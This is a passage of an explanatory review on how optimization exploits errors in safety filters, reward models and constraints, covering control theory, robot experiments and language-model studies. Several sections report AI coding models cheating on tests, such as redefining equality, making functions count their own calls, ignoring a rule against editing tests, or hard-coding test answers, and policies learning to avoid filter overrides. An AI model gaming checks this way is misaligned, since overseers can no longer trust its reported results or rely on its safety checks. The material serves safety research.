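Their method for staying close samples from the passing responses and gives high scores extra weight, but only up to a limit. In the simulation, it kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With the penalty at a fiftieth of its usual strength, the unsafe share reached 15% at N = 8,192. With Skywork on the real prompts, the method was slightly less safe than taking the top-scoring answer (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%), because it also limited the effect of a ranking that favoured safe answers.

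### How far the results reach

The theorems cover N independent responses from a fixed model, not tree search, self-revision or agents that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such adaptive methods could amplify a filter's errors even more, but haven't shown it. Even without adaptation, training can move a model further from the original than best-of-N does. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its KL divergence from the original model is at most the natural logarithm of N, or about 5.5 for N = 256.

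The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. The 9.1% rate at N = 1 is the rate at which it rejects answers that another classifier approved. Some of those answers may be harmless, and harmful answers that both classifiers approve aren't counted. If the two tend to miss the same harmful answers, the true rate could be higher, and the test could even miss an increase with N. All the prompts were harmful requests, so we can learn little from these rates about ordinary use.

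Constrained training also applies pressure through the Lagrange multiplier, which is meant to raise the penalty when harm occurs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example where this fails. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the cost budget is zero. The system trains on a learned model of the world, but the data for that model contained no example of the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions. The real cost raises the multiplier every round, but training multiplies the multiplier by the predicted cost of zero, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action while the multiplier grows without limit. A larger multiplier can't help if the model doesn't predict which action causes harm. The example is a constraint violation rather than gaming, since the real cost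 records the harm, and engineers would notice the growing multiplier.

More data helps to make a learned score reliable under pressure, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on up to M comparisons and optimized against them with a limit K on KL divergence. A much larger reward model stood in for the truth. True performance grew roughly in proportion to:

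√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K passes log M, further optimization stops increasing true reward and can do harm. Ignoring constants, this limit is about 11.5 for M = 100,000 comparisons, and doubling the data raises it by only 0.7. The law held for both best-of-N and a method that reweights the model's probabilities. It describes rewards, but cost models often learn from comparisons too, so they may well have a similar limit.

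### More capable systems

Wachi and colleagues kept the language model fixed and varied only the search. Developers also increase optimization by building larger models and training them longer, but nearly all the evidence on the effects of doing so concerns faulty rewards and tests, not safety limits.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so the change could not be predicted from the results for smaller networks. In the motorway simulation, for example, only the larger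 networks learned to block the on-ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example.

One of the four faulty traffic rewards resembles the town's cameras because it measured speed only near where cars merge. True reward fell suddenly with this one too.

The other four rewards showed no such drop. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and Pan and colleagues counted the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. For another Riverraid reward, a larger network did not lower the true reward, but longer training lowered it after an initial rise. Whether stronger optimization magnifies an error can therefore depend on whether it comes from a larger network or longer training.

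Measurements on recent language models also disagree. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) survey 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*. They warn against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, and say researchers should measure in each case whether a score diverges from its target rather than assume that it does. The results below use different definitions, so their rates aren't comparable.

The clearest evidence that more capable models cheat more comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests for coding tasks so that a program could pass only by violating the written specification. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of one set of these tasks, based on real software repositories, and more capable models generally cheated more often. But newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure also counts only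 successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as honest.

Some of this was constraint gaming in the strict sense. The instructions told the models not to modify the tests. Claude models mostly broke this rule, but OpenAI's models often obeyed it and still defeated the tests. Some redefined equality so that any comparison came out true, and some made a function count its own calls and return different outputs for the same input. Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, which stopped the direct edits but not these workarounds.

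### Equal skill, different behaviour

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file left near the task. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The hard tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Success | Used a shortcut, standard tasks | Used a shortcut, hard tasks |
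|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded at almost the same rate, but o3 took shortcuts far more often. Training seems to matter more than skill. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and took shortcuts more than 20 times as often. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association but not proof, because all of the two models' later training differed. Some of the gap could come from what R1-Zero's training left out.

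More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating, though. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) later extended their coding benchmark, *EvilGenie*, to models released in 2026 and found no significant trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less often. They caution that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

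*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, among models that handle images as well as text, larger ones hacked their reward less, especially when the reward was better designed. But the lowest rate in any combination of model size, reward and data was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Longer searches and harder tasks

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested the adaptive search that Wachi and colleagues' theory leaves out. Zhao's team gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, and let them revise their code repeatedly. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, and the researchers counted the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking.

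Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often widened. Among the search methods, keeping the version with the best visible score gave OpenAI's Codex its largest gap, but gave the open-source agent OpenCode a smaller gap than tree search did.

Zhao and colleagues also found smaller gaps in stronger models, and they describe weaker models as hacking more. I think this goes too far, because a weak programmer who honestly builds each feature but can't make them work together would produce the same gap. One agent certainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but pass rates alone can't distinguish cheating from poor work. The gap may shrink mostly because stronger models write better programs.

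For each tenfold increase in project size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Harder tasks also raised the rate for all 13 of Thaman's models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same pattern in text games for most of the five models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models kept their memory between games, those that had cheated once tended to cheat again.

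*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite. It trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which cheated less on harder programming problems than on easier ones, with rates of 10% to 14% on the hard set. The paper attributes this to the harder problems also making cheating harder. Both results fit the condition from the delivery example. Difficulty makes honest work less rewarding, but a model still has to be skilled enough to use the gap.

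## Do safe-control guarantees hold when the objective pushes against them?

Long searches can lead a system to the rare cases that its safety check gets wrong. Control engineers answer that a safety filter's guarantee covers every controller, including one that searches hard for reward. One objection is that they developed these tools for systems such as water tanks, which don't search for ways to exceed a limit, whereas a learning system might if exceeding it earned reward.

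Much of this objection is mistaken. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the disturbance makes the worst possible push at every instant, and designers who use Simplex assume that they can't trust the main controller. Researchers also study sensors under attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a model in which an adversary alters the state that a policy observes. At every step, the adversary can shift each measured quantity by up to a fixed amount, and it picks the shifts that lower the return most. They prove a limit on the damage:

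loss of return ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R is the size of the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and D is the average change in the policy's action probabilities that the adversary causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies D by 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the limit is informative only when D is below 0.005.

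Safe-control guarantees cover every opponent within the stated bounds, but they assume the problem is stated correctly. Designers can be wrong about how the plant moves, what its sensors measure, or which states belong in the failure set. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) similarly note in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that safety filters usually allow for worst-case disturbances but not for gaps in the model's knowledge. Under an ordinary controller, a mistake in the problem statement matters only if the plant happens to enter the states it affects, but an optimizer steers the plant into those states whenever they earn the most reward.

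### A sensor that reads one metre short

Suppose the cart's position sensor always reads one metre less than the true position x. The filter still limits the speed to 10 minus the reading, which is now 11 − x, so it allows 1 metre per second at the wall, x = 10. A cart commanded to move at 5 metres per second from the start reaches the wall after about 2.8 seconds. If the wall were only a painted line, the cart would cross it and creep towards x = 11, while the sensor reading would never pass 10.

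The comparison covers three controllers. One drives to loading points with displayed positions from 0 to 5, another to points spread evenly over displayed positions from 0 to 10, and the third is a learner that earns more reward the further along the track it gets.

| Controller | Trips that cross the line, accurate sensor | Trips that cross the line, faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Loading points from 0 to 5 | None | None |
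| Loading points from 0 to 10 | None | 1 in 10 |
| Reward rises with position | None | All |

The reward is highest at the limit of what the filter allows, so the learner goes there and stays, whether or not it can detect the sensor error. With an accurate sensor, it would stop just short of the line and do no harm, so a test with a good sensor would not distinguish the three controllers.

Ordinary controllers sometimes reach the edge of the safe region. In the simulations in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many trajectories of the initial, untrained controller got stuck on obstacle boundaries because the controller kept pushing towards a target and the filter kept stopping it. After training, the trajectories reached the target. A filter can also leave a system less room, as in Tomashevskiy's driving tasks. At the intersection, filtering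 cut the minimum distance from 6.4 to 4.1, so a one-unit error in measuring distance would use up a larger share of the gap.

The other two kinds of mistake work in the same way. In the version of the cart with weak brakes and a slippery floor, the filter assumes that a moving cart slides at most one extra metre. Under that assumption, a cart with a speed of 2 and a gap of 2 metres can just stop in time, but if the floor is wet and it slides two extra metres, it hits the wall. A driver who keeps a gap of ten metres never runs into this error, but a learner rewarded for speed near the wall soon does. The failure set can also be wrong. If the designers forgot to include a workbench at x = 8, the original filter lets the cart hit it at 2 metres per second.

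As with the steady wind, adding a margin fixes the problem. Subtracting one from the permitted speed keeps the cart behind the line, though the cart stops a metre early if the sensor is accurate. That is acceptable, but choosing the margin requires knowing the size of the error in advance.

### Training a controller inside the filter

The strongest theoretical reply to the objection comes from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the learner trains in a world where every action has a safe effect. They assume a perfect filter, as Hsu and colleagues define it, and they assume that every episode starts inside the maximal safe set. They then prove three things:

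1. The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges on the filtered task.
3. A policy that is nearly optimal on the filtered task, run through the same filter, earns nearly as much as the best policy that never fails.

A perfect filter therefore keeps the system safe however strongly the reward favours unsafe actions. But the same result shows why an imperfect filter is a problem. With the sensor that reads one metre short, the cart has a perfect filter for a wall at x = 11. The third statement then applies to that wall, so a learner that converges will earn as much as any policy that stays short of x = 11. When reward rises with position, earning that much means crossing the real line, and a better learner will do so more reliably.

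Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car in *Safety Gymnasium*, the successor to *Safety Gym*. In one task, the car drives to a goal inside a walled square with four pillars. In the other, it earns reward for moving fast along a circle inside the walls. They compared two filters. The rollout filter uses model predictive shielding and counts a simulated run as safe if the car comes to a stop. The other uses a neural network's estimate of safety.

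The rollout filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The neural filter had some, though fewer than either CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. Oh and colleagues attribute these violations to approximation error in the network. The policy could have run into those errors by chance or learned to seek them out, and the experiment doesn't show which. The rollout filter's result also comes from a simulation, where the filter can predict the car's motion with the same physics that moves the car.

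*FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy to maximize return through a learned safety filter, with no safety term in the policy's reward. The filter keeps training on stored experience, including unsafe and near-boundary moments, so that it doesn't forget them as the policy changes. This is a sensible defence against a policy that moves into unfamiliar states. The paper includes a lemma about an ideal filter but states that the lemma doesn't guarantee the deployed controller's safety, because the learned filter is only an approximation.

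Policies trained this way can also learn to avoid being overridden, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports for policies that learn a competitive game with the filter in the loop. A low override rate doesn't show that a policy keeps well away from danger. In the cart example, a learner that always asks for exactly 11 − x never triggers an override but still ends up past the line.

### When the model imagines a way out

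Many robots have no simple equations of motion, so researchers now build filters from learned world models. A world model compresses camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and predicts how that state changes with each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton-Jacobi analysis to these predictions, using a latent state of 544 numbers. A learned classifier defines the failure set by labeling latent states as safe or failed. Training therefore produces all three of the parts that a designer can get wrong.

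Seo and colleagues trained a model on a simulated car that had to avoid two forbidden regions, but the data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would "teleport" to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will approve the action. The filter's fallback policy learns from the same predictions, so it can also learn escape routes that don't exist.

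Their repair trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much their predictions differ. When the disagreement exceeds a limit, the filter treats the state as a failure, so it steers away from situations that the model can't predict reliably. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions, in percent. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

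| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Latent filter, no uncertainty limit | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Limit on gaps in the model's knowledge | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Limit on all uncertainty, including ordinary randomness | 54 | 18 | 28 |

The uncertainty limit cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but one attempt in five still failed. The limit in the last row was slightly safer, but it so often kept the robot from finishing that the robot succeeded less often than with no filter.

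In a test with the simulated car, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated limit, but only 43% when the researchers raised the limit by 0.3. They had set the calibrated limit using data that resembled the training data, which ensures that the filter rarely rejects familiar situations but not that it catches every unfamiliar one. They claim no formal guarantee for the whole system, and they add that the model's prediction can be wrong even in a situation that is rightly classed as familiar. An optimizer could exploit such a case if it scored well on the objective, because the predictors would all agree on the wrong answer.

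### When the harm does not show

A filter can also fail because the sensors don't record the harm. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, simulated a vehicle that could warm up on a hot plate but had to leave before it overheated. A colour camera showed the overheating only after the vehicle had left the plate, while an infrared camera showed the heat directly.

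The filter's safety policy accelerated off the plate in time when it had both cameras, but stayed there when it had only the colour camera. The failure classifier could recognize a burnt vehicle only after it had left the plate, so the policy could avoid every recorded failure by staying there and burning. The safety mechanism itself gamed the constraint, since the policy's only goal was safety. This resembles Armstrong's cleaning robot that learns to hide the broken vase, although the vehicle had no observer to deceive.

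In a physical version of the experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials. In many of these cases the filter did intervene, but its fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

A standard accuracy score would have hidden much of this problem, because most moments were safe and a high score was easy to get. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of moments as safe or unsafe using the colour images, and 97% using infrared. An estimate of how much information the images contain about safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 for colour and 0.80 for infrared.

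Kim and colleagues repaired the colour-only filter by training its world model to predict the infrared images as well. The deployed robot still had only the colour camera, but it now lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It tended to lift too early and at widely varying temperatures, because it had learned how to respond to heat but still couldn't measure it. This repair works only if the designers know which hidden quantity matters and have a sensor for it during training.

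The camera's view is only part of the problem, because the encoder that compresses the images can also drop information the safety filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters built on three latent states: one made for planning, one trained jointly, and one trained for safety. With the first two, the encoder grouped almost every safe movement with a hazardous one, so the filter couldn't tell them apart. With the third, this happened to fewer than half of the safe movements. When the researchers calibrated all three filters to accept the same share of hazards, the one using the safety-trained state refused about half as many safe actions as the others. The difference disappeared only when the filters were allowed to accept a fifth of the hazards.

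Calibration of this kind is the most common form of safety margin for learned filters, and an optimizer can undermine it. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour-only model assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused spills. The researchers used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spilling movements. With full bottles, the calibrated filter let the robot spill in 14% of trials, close to the target. But it also blocked 82% of harmless pours from empty bottles, compared with 40% for a model with a touch sensor.

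The 12% figure assumes that future movements resemble the recorded ones. That was true in the experiment, because the same fixed policy produced both. A policy that kept training against the filter would change its movements, keeping those that passed the filter and earned reward. The recorded spills would then be little help in predicting the new policy's spills. So even a correctly calibrated error rate is a weaker guarantee for a learner than for a fixed controller.

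In Kim's and Seo's experiments, either the filter's own safety policy exploited the error or the task policy was fixed. Neither team trained a task policy for reward against a filter with a known fault. Their results show that errors in models and measurements can defeat a filter, and that optimization can find those errors, but not how much more often a reward-seeking controller would exploit them.

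### Bounding an undetected attacker

Secure control is a branch of control theory that deals with deliberate attacks on sensors and commands. Many control systems have a detector that compares each sensor reading with a model's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Researchers in secure control study how much damage an attacker can do without setting off the alarm. This problem resembles constraint gaming, with the alarm limit as the specified constraint and the damage as the breach of the intended one.

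The results usually take the form of a bound on how far the plant can drift from where the controller believes it to be. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the attacker can add at most τ to the hidden error at each step without an alarm, and a share a of the existing error survives each correction by the control system. Then:

new error ≤ a × old error + τ

If a is less than 1, repeating this step gives:

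largest hidden error ≤ τ / (1 − a)

With τ = 0.05 metres and a = 0.9, the error cannot exceed 0.5 metres. The cart's designers could subtract 0.5 from the permitted speed and keep the guarantee against any attacker who avoids the alarm. If a = 1, nothing corrects the error, and it can reach 1 metre after 20 steps. If a is greater than 1, the error can grow exponentially and no margin is large enough. Lowering τ shrinks the bound, but the detector then raises more false alarms from ordinary noise.

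A bound that holds against a deliberate attacker also holds for a learner that causes the same errors by accident, because the bound doesn't depend on intent. It is therefore one of the few results that directly limit the damage a system can do while satisfying a constraint. But it covers only errors that could make readings differ from predictions. On the hot plate, the colour camera showed a vehicle with no visible burns, exactly as the model expected, so lowering the alarm limit would not have helped.

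### Guardrails for language models

Most guardrails for language models classify text and refuse whatever looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that guardrails should target the consequences of an output instead, because that is where harm lies. Refusing can also be dangerous. For example, if an AI is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause a crash.

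One guardrail adapts the safety filter to AI agents. It treats the agent's text output as an action and estimates how close the world will come to failure if the agent takes it. If the estimate is bad, a trained fallback policy proposes a safer action. Designers define failure by outcomes, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. The same guardrail can protect different language models without access to their weights. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the researchers report that it detected danger more accurately than existing guardrails and better balanced safety with task performance.

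Each guardrail's designers define the failure set here. Outcomes are a better basis for that definition than wording, but they still leave gaps. For example, a shopping agent could keep the bank balance above the limit by putting purchases on a credit card. The guardrail also has to judge outcomes from text, so a web page that hides a monthly renewal fee would have the same effect as a faulty sensor.

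The guardrail is also weaker than the original Hamilton-Jacobi method because it averages over what might happen next instead of assuming the worst disturbance within bounds. It could therefore approve a purchase that usually leaves the user just above the limit but occasionally far below it, much as a limit on average cost can hide a rare harmful response. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version of the calculation but use the simpler one.

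*Human-AI Safety*, by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, retains a worst-case analysis. The AI plays a game against an imagined user who may do anything within a predicted range of behaviour. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave is unsafe because the child might choose a metal one, so the filter would specify a microwave-safe bowl. They prove that the filter works for any task policy and any user behaviour within the predicted range.

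Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, the states in which a person's critical needs go unmet, from the inferred failure set, the states in which the AI infers that this may have happened. Their theorem's guarantee covers only the inferred set, because the AI can't always detect the harm. In their example, a chatbot makes a racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the inferred set could come from explicit rules written by society, common sense a model learned from its training data, needs that users state, and unstated needs that the AI infers. In most of these cases, a learned model turns the source into a set of states. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to improve as models become more capable. That may hold for recognizing hazards, but a more capable model is also better at finding what its own filter misses. In their design,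 the filter works on the same internal state as the model it checks. If developers kept training that model for reward, the state could change in ways that blur the hazards, as happened with the planning and jointly trained encoders in the robot experiments. A separate encoder for the filter would reduce this risk.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect the method to give only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so very rare but catastrophic events could still happen. They also say that nobody without authorization should be able to remove or alter the safety filter.

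### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a more ambitious plan to extend proofs to AI systems in general. The plan has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The rollout filter of Oh and colleagues is a small version of this plan, with a simulator as the world model, walls and pillars as the specification, and a simulated stop as the check.

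The specification has the same role as the failure set, and people have to write or approve it, perhaps with help from AI. The proof holds however hard the AI optimizes, as long as the world model and the specification are right. An error in either has the same effect as the faulty sensor or the forgotten workbench, and a strong optimizer would be more likely than a weak one to find it.

Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), focuses on this gap. He argues that a proof is about symbols, not the world, that the threats people care about most are too complex to model well, and that nobody can measure the world's present state accurately enough. These objections are strongest for open-ended harms, such as an AI manipulating people or helping to make a weapon. They are weaker for a machine in a known setting, where engineers have relied on models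 for decades. A proof that covers only some failures can also still help, because it removes those failures from the optimizer's options.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, adopted the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The programme has concentrated on bounded systems, such as energy networks, where the specification is easier to write. Success there would be good evidence that the verifier works, but much weaker evidence that anyone can specify harm in a conversation.

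### An experiment with a planted fault

We don't yet know whether a reward-seeking policy finds errors in its filter more often than chance, or whether more training makes this worse. The rollout filter in *Safety Gymnasium* would be a good place to test this. It allowed no violations when it was correct, so any violation after a researcher plants a fault must come from the fault.

The researcher would introduce one fault at a time. To test the model, they could make the filter underestimate how far the car slides. To test the measurement, they could make the filter place one pillar half a metre from its true position. To test the failure set, they could leave one pillar out. The reward would need two versions, one in which the best route passes through the fault and one in which it doesn't.

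Four controllers would then drive with each faulty filter active: one that acts at random, one that follows fixed rules, one that learned the task without a filter, and one that learned it with the faulty filter. The experiment would score the results at several points during training, using a measure of collisions that none of the controllers trained on.

If the policy trained with the faulty filter collides no more often than the policy trained without one, the usual guarantees weaken only gradually, and engineers can treat these errors as noise. If its collisions rise with training, and only when the fault lies on the best route, engineers should be as suspicious of the filter's errors as they are of errors in a reward. The experiment should then be repeated with a calibrated margin held fixed while the policy keeps training. If collisions rise above the calibrated rate, designers would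 have to recalibrate the filter after every round of training or use worst-case margins instead.
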